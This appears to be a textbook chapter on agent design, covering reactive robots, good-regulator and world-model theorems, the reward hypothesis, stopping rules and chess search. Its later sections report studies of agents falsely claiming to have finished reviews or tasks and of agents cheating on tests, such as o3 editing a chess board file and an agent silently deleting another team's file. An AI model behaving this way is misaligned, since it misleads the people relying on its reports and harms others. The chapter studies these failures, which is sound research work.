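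Herbert, built by Brooks's student Jonathan Connell, wandered around offices at MIT and collected empty soda cans. Its parts barely communicated. The part that located cans drove the robot until a can was in front of the arm, but sent the arm no message. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and started to reach when they stopped turning. The hand closed when something broke a beam of light between its fingers. If someone took the can away at the last moment, the hand stayed open, and the robot had no stored record of the can to correct.

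This works as long as the robot can sense whatever it needs to know. Herbert could not go back for a particular can it had passed the day before. Brooks left open how many layers one could add before their interactions became unmanageable, and how complex behavior could become without central representations. Maja Matarić, also in his laboratory, wanted a robot that could return to places it had visited, and her robot Toto did this by building a map. The map was a network of landmarks spread over many small processes instead of a central list. Commercial robots also began to use maps. The early Roomba vacuum cleaners from iRobot, a company Brooks co-founded, mostly bumped into things and turned, while later models map the house.

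### The good regulator theorem

Two decades before Brooks's paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) presented what looks like a proof that he was wrong. It claimed that regulating a system well requires making a model of it, and that the brain must therefore model its surroundings.

In their setup, a system is in some state $s$, and each state has a fixed probability. At an airport, $s$ might include the positions of the aircraft and the fuel in their tanks. The regulator, here the control tower, makes a response $r$, and $s$ and $r$ together determine an outcome $z$. Regulation is successful when the outcomes have the lowest possible *entropy*,

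$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z),$$

which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes become more varied.

The proof first shows that an optimal regulator produces only one outcome in each state. If its responses in some state led to two different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by producing the more common outcome more often. If several responses lead to the same outcome, the regulator can settle on one of them without raising the entropy. It then follows a fixed rule $r = h(s)$, and Conant and Ashby call a regulator that follows such a rule a model of the system.

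Conant and Ashby admit that some optimal regulators don't follow a fixed rule, but dismiss these as unnecessarily complex, so the word "every" in their title is too strong. The word "model" is a bigger problem, because the rule need not predict anything. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest optimal regulator always holds the putter at one arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees. That is a fixed rule, so by Conant and Ashby's definition the putter's angle is a model of the hole's location.

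Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof lets the regulator respond to the state itself, so a regulator that copied the state would count as a model without having worked anything out. Low entropy is also a strange standard of success. One commenter on Wentworth's post imagined a regulator that could keep the streets clean only some of the time, but could reliably leave them full of trash by doing nothing. By this standard it should do nothing, because that gives the lower entropy. Another commenter replied that "good" here only means good at keeping things regular. Conant and Ashby do define it that way, but then we can learn little from the theorem about agents with goals.

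Conant and Ashby's best example in favor of prediction is how a cow regulates its temperature. If its blood cools, a center in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But when someone blows ice-cold air past the animal, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. A thermostat responds only to errors, whereas a regulator that responds to their cause could in principle prevent them entirely. Still, a fixed reflex that makes the muscles produce heat when the skin gets cold would be enough for this. Natural selection may have built the prediction into the reflex, in which case the cow itself doesn't need to predict anything.

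### Two repairs

Wentworth found four conditions that together mean a regulator must hold something like a model. The regulator must make the best possible decisions. Its information must arrive in at least two parts, so that it has to store something from the first part until the second arrives. It must store as little as possible. The second part of the information must determine which of many tasks the regulator faces, and any two different beliefs about the system must call for different actions in at least one of those tasks. Under these conditions, the regulator stores something equivalent to a belief state computed from the first part of the information.

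A variant of the tiger problem shows why the range of tasks matters. Suppose the agent listens for a while and only then learns the penalty for opening the tiger's door. It can then open a door or walk away with nothing. If the penalty is always 100, it should open a door only when one side leads by at least two reports, so it needs to remember only "left", "right" or "neither". If the penalty could be anything, a lead of one report is enough for penalties up to about 57, a lead of two for penalties up to 321, and a lead of three for penalties up to 1,820. The agent therefore has to remember which side leads and by exactly how much, which determines the probability that the tiger is behind each door.

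This is a real result about memory, but the agent stores a belief about the present, such as where the tiger is, and that belief alone does not predict what an action will do. A later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), extends the original theorem to systems in which chance also affects the outcome.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the claim that every good regulator has a model, but changes what having a model means. It calls an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The thermostat and the simplified room have such a set: just after each decision, the room is at 19.4 or 20.0 degrees if the thermostat's bit is "on", and at 20.6, 20.3, 20.0 or 19.7 if it is "off".

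An observer can treat these lists as the thermostat's beliefs. While the bit is "on", the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19.4 or 20.0. Someone who believed this and heated the room for one step would expect 20.0 or 20.6. If the reading is then 20.6, the bit changes to "off", and the list for "off" includes 20.6. The new belief is less precise than the reading allows, but Virgo and colleagues let an agent forget information. They prove that an observer can attribute consistent beliefs of this kind to every good regulator.

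The theorem's "every" includes even a doorstop, which has only one state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes. At the other extreme, the beliefs attributed to a detective who eliminates suspects one by one would follow what the detective has found out. Virgo and colleagues accept both cases and say that some models are trivial. They also stress that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system. The drawback of this generality is that the theorem runs in both directions. An agent regulates well exactly when the observer can attribute suitable beliefs to it, so those beliefs redescribe the agent's success and can't also explain it.

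### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

A thermostat only ever has one task. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examines what must be true of an agent that can pursue many different goals, and its result is much stronger than the earlier theorems.

In the paper, the environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state. Given a goal and the history so far, it chooses its action without randomness.

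A goal is a series of sub-goals to reach in order, or a choice between several such series. For instance, a maintenance robot's goal might be to either carry out a sequence of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest series. The agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable chance. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works or how it learned.

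They then show how to calculate the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose we don't know how often a search on a high battery leaves Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot with a low one. We offer the robot, which currently has a low battery, a goal with two options. Both require ten searches on a high battery, with recharging in between as needed. One option succeeds if at most $r$ of the searches leave the battery low, and the other succeeds if more than $r$ do. We also require a different first action for each option, waiting for one and recharging for the other, so the robot's first move reveals its choice and the ten searches don't have to be carried out.

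An ideal robot picks whichever option is more likely to succeed. If the true probability is 0.5, "at most four" has a 38% chance and "at most five" has a 62% chance, so the robot switches from "more than" to "at most" when $r$ reaches 5. If the probability were 0.3, it would switch at 3. Dividing the switching point by ten therefore estimates the probability. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function.

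A less than ideal agent may switch a little early or late. Richens and colleagues prove that, for a true probability $P$ and an estimate $\hat P$,

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$ and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the error is at most about 0.07 if the agent maintains that rate up to depth 1,001.

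The bound is much less informative about rare events. With a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the permitted error for an event with a probability of 0.001 is about 0.005, or five times that probability. An agent could meet the standard and have almost no information about such events, which may be the ones that matter most in driving.

Few real agents would meet this standard, because it applies to every goal. Richens and colleagues tested agents that fall short of it. They generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on records of random behavior. At every depth they tried, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. A simplified version of the extraction method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle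 deeper goals, as the bound would suggest. The environments were tiny, but the result makes it less likely that the theorem depends on perfect coverage of goals.

The theorem depends on goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only has to bring about some state immediately, even a perfect agent's choices put no limits on the probabilities. For example, a robot that searches because it wants a low battery on the next step shows only that searching is at least as likely as waiting to produce one. Both chances could be 1%, or both could be 99%.

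### Coin flips, hidden states and causes

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that always tosses a coin between the two options gets at least half the best chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing. The error bound is also looser. With $P = 0.5$, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, it is about 0.12 instead of 0.07.

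Cifuentes also found simpler questions. We can ask the can-collecting robot to choose between one search that leaves the battery low and several searches in a row that all leave it high. If it prefers a run of three but not a run of four, then $(1-P)^3 \ge P \ge (1-P)^4$, so $P$ is between 0.28 and 0.32. For an ideal agent, this method's error shrinks in proportion to $\log n/n$, faster than with the earlier method. It also requires far fewer goals.

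The strangest extension is to partially observed environments, where the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required attempts, perhaps without ever noticing that it has succeeded. Its only intelligent decision is the first one, when it chooses the more likely option. The agent therefore needs to know the odds, but not how to find its way around. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, and everything looked the same, every policy would do equally well and nobody could recover anything from them. The proof might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

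An earlier theorem concerns changes to the environment rather than to the goal. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent that can still make nearly optimal decisions after a wide range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model. This holds even if the agent is told what has changed. In one example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them and therefore has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. The proof covers only single decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis.

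Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes more knowledge than coping with new goals. An agent can plan well if it knows only that low barometer readings and low air pressure occur together. But if someone jams the needle, the agent also has to know which causes the other.

### Containing a model and using one

Richens and colleagues take their theorem to mean that there is no model-free path to general agents. They caution that it proves only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses this model to plan or for anything else. How much that matters depends partly on what counts as a world model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that the term has no settled meaning and that even a policy can be viewed as containing a world model implicitly. If an implicit model counts, the theorem shows that agents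 that meet its assumptions need a world model.

For Thobani, a genuine model makes predictions that an agent can use to guide its behavior, and it may also have to work, at least to some degree, without constant input from the thing it models. This is stricter than the definition of an internal model in a modern successor to Conant and Ashby's theorem. Thobani shows that the suspension spring of a bicycle riding over rough ground meets that definition, because the spring's length corresponds exactly to the height of the ground. But the bicycle doesn't use the spring's length to predict anything. The spring also carries information about the ground only while the ground is pushing on it, so it can't simulate the next bump in advance.

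The agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem come closer to Thobani's requirement than the spring does, because their choices depend on what would happen in searches they haven't made. But they still don't meet it. Cifuentes's questions are few enough that, for an environment with few states, a designer could work out the right first moves and store them in a small table. Anyone could then calculate the transition probabilities from the table, even though nothing in the agent calculates them or could apply them to another goal.

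An agent that can pursue every goal up to depth $n$ can't feasibly rely on a complete table. By Cifuentes's count, the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with $n$, so the table would be as impractical as Russell and Norvig's table for chess. A program small enough to build must generate its answers in some other way. The obvious way is to store the transition probabilities and plan with them, but the theorem doesn't rule out other designs.

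Researchers can test whether an agent uses a model by altering its internal representations and checking whether its behavior changes. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022), who trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions outside the range of its training data. This shows that the network used its representation of the board, but not that it predicted how moves would change the board.

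Richens and colleagues worry that such tests are circular, because a system whose behavior changes consistently after every such alteration would already have to contain a causal model. This worry seems overstated for the Othello experiment. The network's predictions could have ignored the altered board, which would have shown that the network did not use the representation the researchers had found.

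## Goals, and knowing when to stop

A world model helps an agent predict the results of its actions, and the goal ranks those results. Designers can give an agent a goal in several forms, which may lead to different behavior even when they describe the same task. Suppose a robot has to tidy a child's room with ten toys on the floor, an empty toy box, and a glass vase on a low table.

The designer could describe a *target state*, as Shakey's operators did, in which every toy is in the box. This is easy to test, but it treats all failures alike, so putting nine toys in the box counts the same as putting in none. A robot that smashes the vase on the way still succeeds. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, find the same problem in a textbook grid puzzle with a goal square and a square on fire. If the task is to reach the goal quickly, walking into the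 fire and never leaving the starting square count as equal failures.

A *reward* at every step gives credit for partial success. But if the robot gets a point whenever a toy goes into the box, it can earn more by repeatedly taking one toy out and putting it back than by finishing. Subtracting a point whenever a toy comes out fixes this, because removing and replacing a toy then earns nothing.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each complete outcome, and the agent chooses the action with the highest average utility. Suppose each toy in the box is worth 1 and a broken vase −50. The robot should then fetch a toy from under the table if this has a 1% chance of breaking the vase (an average loss of 0.5), but not if the chance is 3% (a loss of 1.5). But someone has to choose the −50, and Abel and colleagues quote a remark by Michael Littman and others about how hard it is to assign a meaningful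 number to a scuffed wall or a dropped fork.

An *instruction* in words, such as "tidy the room", doesn't need numbers. It also covers the vase without mentioning it, provided the agent has learned that people want their vases intact. But the agent now has to interpret the goal as well as pursue it. A half-finished jigsaw on the floor might be clutter, or someone might still be working on it.

Any of these forms can describe something to reach once or something to maintain, the distinction Poole and Mackworth drew for the coffee robot and the heating. If the child empties the toy box again, a robot that had to tidy the room once is finished, but one that has to keep it tidy must start again. Many tasks combine the two. To fix a bug, an agent must make a failing test pass while keeping every other test passing, so it can stop only when they all pass.

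### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected total of a reward. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that reinforcement learning textbooks also use "goal" for ordinary accomplishments such as grasping a spoon. The hypothesis implies that a reward can represent any such goal.

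John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains that if McCarthy's definition and Sutton's reward hypothesis are both right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

On one reading, the hypothesis is trivially true. Suppose the goal is to follow a particular policy, with a fixed action for each state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a reward of +1 for the right action and −1 for any other always works. But whoever writes this reward must already know the right action in every state, so the agent has nothing left to work out.

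Abel and colleagues consider richer tasks, which Alice has to convey to Bob, an agent that maximizes reward. Alice may want Bob to follow any policy from an acceptable set, or she may rank policies, or rank the sequences of states and actions that Bob might go through. She has to convey the task with a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel and colleagues prove that each of these three kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can convey.

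In their simplest example, Bob must always move in the same direction on a grid. Any of the four directions will do, and the state is Bob's position. A smaller case, with the same structure as another of their examples, shows what goes wrong. Suppose the tidying robot has to sort red and blue blocks into a left box and a right box, one color per box. It doesn't matter which color goes in which box. Red and blue blocks arrive in turn, and the state is the color of the block the robot is holding.

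Let the rewards be $a$ for putting a red block on the left, $b$ for red on the right, $c$ for blue on the left and $d$ for blue on the right. The two acceptable policies earn $a+d$ and $b+c$ for each pair of blocks. The two unacceptable ones, which put everything in one box, earn $a+c$ and $b+d$. Alice needs both of the first two sums to be larger than both of the others, but

$$(a+d) + (b+c) = (a+c) + (b+d),$$

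so this is impossible. Discounting would give the red and blue rewards different weights, but the same argument would apply.

More generally, if two policies are both optimal under a Markov reward, a policy that follows one of them in some states and the other in the rest is optimal too. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses this fact to show that no Markov reward can make a random policy the only optimal one. For example, if playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, the three moves must be equally good, so playing rock every time is also optimal.

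Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and found that some were inexpressible in nearly every setting they tried. Tasks were harder to express when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also give an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Finally, they prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so Alice needs to know where Bob will be working.

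One reply is that the state in these examples is too small. If the robot's state included which box held the red blocks, Alice could reward it for putting each new block with others of its color. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and others resolved such counterexamples in 2022 with a simple procedure for enlarging the state. So whether a Markov reward can express a task depends on how the designer describes the environment.

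### The conditions for the hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues begin with preferences over histories, and over lotteries between histories, instead of preferences over policies. They then work out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. Four of their conditions come from the economic theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
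- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: A is at least as good as B exactly when a gamble between A and C is at least as good as the same gamble between B and C.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these four conditions if and only if some utility function $u$ represents them, meaning that the preferred lottery always has the higher average utility. The agent's reward at each step could then be the change in the utility of its history so far, but calculating that change may require the whole history.

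A Markov reward needs a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call *temporal γ-indifference*. They prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there are a reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, both depending only on the current step, such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Here $t$ is one step (an observation and an action), and $h$ is whatever follows it. Since the discount can vary from step to step, the theorem covers both endless tasks and tasks that end.

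The equation implies that adding the same first step to two futures can shrink or remove the difference between them, but can't reverse it. Sorting the blocks breaks this condition. After a red block goes left, it is better for the next blue block to go right, but after a red block goes right, it is better for the blue block to go left.

Abel and colleagues also give a counterexample in which Alice cares what Bob would do in a state he never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case from the start because two policies that always produce the same history should count as equally good.

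The dispute is now about the conditions, and reasonable goals can break them. Suppose a parent wants the robot to tidy as many toys as possible but caps the risk to the vase at 5%. The careful plan tidies eight toys with no risk. The fast plan tidies ten with a 10% risk, which is over the cap, so the careful plan is better. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot works at all. The careful plan then tidies four toys on average, still with no risk, and the fast plan tidies five with a 5% risk, which is within the cap. The fast plan is now better, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues find the same problem in *constrained* decision processes, where the agent must maximize one reward while keeping the total of another within a limit.

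A parent who thinks that no amount of tidying justifies any risk to the child rejects continuity. A robot that followed this ranking would hardly move, because every movement carries some risk. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that writing down a reward function rules out values that can't be compared. A designer who sees no way to rank justice against mercy still has to assign numbers to them.

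Psychologists have found that people's choices often violate the first four conditions. Bowling and colleagues answer that people's goals are distinct from how they pursue them, and that the theorem concerns only goals that someone can express rationally. This answer covers violations that are mistakes, but a cap on risk is usually deliberate. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that open-ended evolution involves a kind of goal-directed behavior that the hypothesis was not designed to capture.

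The reward hypothesis is therefore true of some goals and false of others, and we know what separates the two. But the theorem doesn't make a suitable reward easy to find. The designer still has to decide how large the penalty for breaking the vase should be.

### Test, operate, test, exit

The loop also needs a stop condition. In 1960, the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram put one at the center of their account of behavior. Psychologists then treated stimulus and response as the basic unit of behavior, and the three proposed replacing it with the *test-operate-test-exit* unit, or TOTE. A person tests whether the goal is met, acts if it isn't, and tests again, stopping once it is met.

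*Information Processing Theory (G. Miller)* summarizes their standard example, hammering a nail. The person tests whether the nail's head is flush with the surface. If it sticks up, they hammer. Hammering includes a smaller unit with its own test, which is whether the hammer is up. If the hammer is down, the person raises it. Once it is up, this smaller unit ends, and the person strikes the nail and checks it again. For a nail that needs three blows, the person checks the nail four times and raises the hammer three times.

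Passing an inner loop's test is little evidence that the outer loop's test will pass. When someone hammers a nail, for example, every swing can go perfectly while the nail bends. A coding agent has similar layers. It may edit a file until the program compiles, repeat this until the tests pass, and repeat all of that until the user is satisfied. An agent that stops once the program compiles has completed only the innermost loop.

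The nail test also leaves the person no way to give up. If there is a steel plate behind the wood, the nail will never be flush, and the person will hammer forever, like the sphex wasp with its caterpillar. A practical loop needs a second exit, such as a maximum number of blows or a rule to stop once the nail no longer moves.

### Why check only three times?

Anyone can see whether a nail is flush, but most tests are less conclusive. Suppose a coding agent has fixed a bug, and there is a 20% chance that the fix contains a mistake. Each check finds an existing mistake half the time, and the agent can correct any mistake it finds. After $k$ checks that find nothing, the probability that a mistake remains is

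$$q_k = \frac{0.2 \times 0.5^k}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5^k}.$$

The chance that the agent is wrong about having succeeded falls with every check but never reaches zero. If its only goal is to make success as probable as possible, another check always helps a little, so it always has a reason to check again. This is true even when the target state is simple. A robot that sees ten toys in the box could have miscounted, so it should look again.

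A penalty for each step gives the agent a reason to stop. Suppose a correct fix scores 100, a faulty one scores 0, and each check subtracts 2. One more check then adds $100 \times 0.5 \times q_k$ to the expected score, before the penalty.

| Checks so far, all finding nothing | Chance of a remaining mistake | Value of one more check | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 10.0 | Check |
| 1 | 11.1% | 5.6 | Check |
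| 2 | 5.9% | 2.9 | Check |
| 3 | 3.0% | 1.5 | Stop |

The agent should stop when the expected gain from the next check is smaller than the penalty for making it, which here is after three checks. Stopping then earns 92.0 on average, compared with 80 for no checks, 91.2 for at most two and 91.6 for at most four. If the penalty were only 0.1 per check, the agent should stop after seven. Discounting can also give the agent a reason to stop, because each check delays the payoff. With no penalty and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent should stop after four checks.

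The designer could instead tell the agent to stop once it is 95% sure, which here also happens after three checks. The stop condition matters because a goal of being at least 95% sure would let the agent either stop at that point or keep checking forever.

The calculation assumes that each check has an independent chance of finding the mistake. Running the same test twice usually gives the same result, so the second run costs 2 and leaves the risk at 11.1%. As in the tiger problem, the agent also has to know how reliable its information is.

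### Who decides that the task is done?

The agent in this calculation earns 100 only if the fix is correct. If it instead earned 100 whenever it reported that the fix was correct, a check would be worth nothing to it, and the best number of checks would be zero. So it matters a great deal whether the agent, a person or an automatic test decides that the task is done.

Language model agents usually decide for themselves when to stop, and they sometimes stop too early or too late. Cemri and colleagues (2025) identified 14 types of failure in seven frameworks for running several agents together, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that in 12.4% of these failures the agents did not recognize when the task was complete, and in 6.2% they stopped too early. Another 8.2% involved a missing or incomplete check of the result, and 9.1% involved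 a check that gave the wrong answer.

Which mistake is more common depends on the task. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) compares single agents with teams. Single agents stopped too early more often than teams did on research and office tasks, where the steps depend little on one another. On programming tasks with long chains of dependent steps, teams were more likely to deadlock, with agents stuck waiting for each other.

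Stopping early would matter less if agents reported it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files and report how they had scoped the review. One task, for example, was to look for security problems in a billing service. All the files would fit in each model's context window. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

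In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the final report was misleading. Of the incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with the agent explicitly claiming to have read everything, and another 27.5% ended without the agent disclosing the gap. The rate of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. When agents had to delegate work to other agents, more runs covered every file, but reports on incomplete reviews were no less likely to be misleading.

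Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to a partial review missed 77%, but their users knew there was more to check. Smyth and colleagues designed the five scenarios to be demanding, partly because agents rarely overclaimed on simpler ones, so these rates shouldn't be applied to all tasks.

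They suggest two explanations but tested neither. Graders in training may have rewarded convincing reports without checking the work. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported, in which case training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. OpenAI had tried to reduce false claims in an earlier model, o3, by giving it impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

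A person who reads only the final report therefore can't judge success reliably, and using another language model as the judge doesn't solve the problem. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer service conversations in which the database showed whether the agent had changed the booking or issued the refund. Most succeeded, but agents claimed success in 45% of the failed airline conversations and 47% of the failed shop conversations. Advani then asked language models to judge from the conversations whether the agent had completed the task. Even with the full task specification, no model scored above 0.65 on a measure where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. The models tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple statistical classifier trained on the wording of the conversations scored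 0.83.

In a third domain, telephone support, the simulated customer could check independently whether the problem was solved, and agents claimed success in only 3% of failures. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one domain with 15 false claims, and Advani cautions that something else about that domain could explain the difference.

### Passing the test by cheating

An automatic test doesn't depend on the agent's report, but it checks only what its designer thought to include. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 had to beat a chess engine that was far too strong for it. It never won normally, and in 88% of runs it hacked the environment, for instance by editing the file that stored the board.

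In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the average share of runs with cheating for 20 models across 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the full range:

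| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures are imprecise (the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It reached the target state by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and it finished without reporting the deletion.

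The rates depend on the task as well as the model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity challenges and found that 37.1% of all passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. All five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

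Adding the missing condition to the instruction only partly solves the problem. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four models cheated more with the added instructions.

Rejecting the cheated work is not enough either when agents can see each other's attempts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again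 on new problems, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work.

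## Choosing an action: the case of chess

The rules of chess fix most of the loop. A player sees the opponent's move, makes one legal move in reply, and repeats this until the game ends. Every player has the same goal and stop condition, so chess programs differ mainly in how they choose a move.

### Looking up the answer

The most direct method is a table that lists the right move for every situation. Russell and Norvig's lookup table has $10^{150}$ or more rows, but many are redundant because different games often reach the same position, where the same move is best. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) considered a smaller "dictionary" with one entry per position, including castling rights and other details that a picture of the board omits. He counted the ways to arrange all 32 pieces on 64 squares and got about $10^{43}$. *Learning to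 Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, gives $10^{47}$, and a table of either size would be too large to store.

Filling in the entries would be just as impractical. In principle, a program could follow every line of play to the end of the game and work backward to find which moves win. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves per turn and 40 moves per side, which gives $10^{120}$ lines of play. At a million lines per second, choosing the first move would take more than $10^{90}$ years.

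The method does work when few pieces are left. Programmers start from finished positions and calculate backward, storing the best move for every position they reach. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes such tables in Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The tables covered every position with up to six pieces and some with seven.

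### Reacting to the position

In simple games, a short rule can replace the whole table. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. The rule Shannon gives is to write the size of each pile in binary and leave the opponent an even number of ones in every column. With piles of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), only the middle column has an odd number of ones, so the winning move is to take two matches from the pile of three. A machine that follows this rule plays perfectly without considering its opponent's replies.

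Some chess endings are nearly as simple. In 1914 Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a machine that played a king and rook against a lone king. It followed a fixed set of rules and forced checkmate whatever its human opponent did.

For chess as a whole, players have only rough principles, such as that a queen is worth about nine pawns. Shannon combined several of these into an *evaluation function*, which gives a position a score from White's point of view:

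$$f = 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5\,\Delta W + 0.1\,\Delta M.$$

Each $\Delta$ is White's number minus Black's, for queens, rooks, bishops, knights ($N$), pawns, weak pawns ($W$) and available moves ($M$). (Shannon also gave each king a value of 200, so that no other advantage could outweigh losing it.)

A program that made whichever move gives the highest score would play terribly. When White's queen captures Black's, for example, White is nine points ahead until Black recaptures. Shannon concluded that the score is meaningful only in quiet positions, with no exchanges in progress.

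### Looking ahead

Shannon's solution was to have the computer try out moves and replies in memory before scoring anything. The rules of chess are a perfect world model, except that they don't predict which reply the opponent will choose. Shannon assumed the opponent would choose the reply with the lowest score for White. White should therefore choose the move whose worst outcome is best, a method now called *minimax*.

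Suppose the position is even, White is considering three moves, and Black has three replies to each. (A real position would have about 30 of each.)

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: move a rook to an open file | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| B: take a defended pawn with the queen | −8.0 | +1.0 (skipped) | +1.1 (skipped) | −8.0 or lower |
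| C: take a defended knight with a bishop | +3.0 | 0.0 | +0.1 (skipped) | 0.0 or lower |

A program that scored the position right after its own move would choose C, which puts White three points ahead for the moment. Minimax chooses A because Black can answer C by taking the bishop.

The program can reach this decision by scoring only six of the nine positions. After examining A, it has a move worth +0.3. The first reply to B takes White's queen, so B is worth at most −8, and the program can skip the other two replies because they can't make B any better for White. The second reply to C shows that C is worth at most 0, so the program can skip the third.

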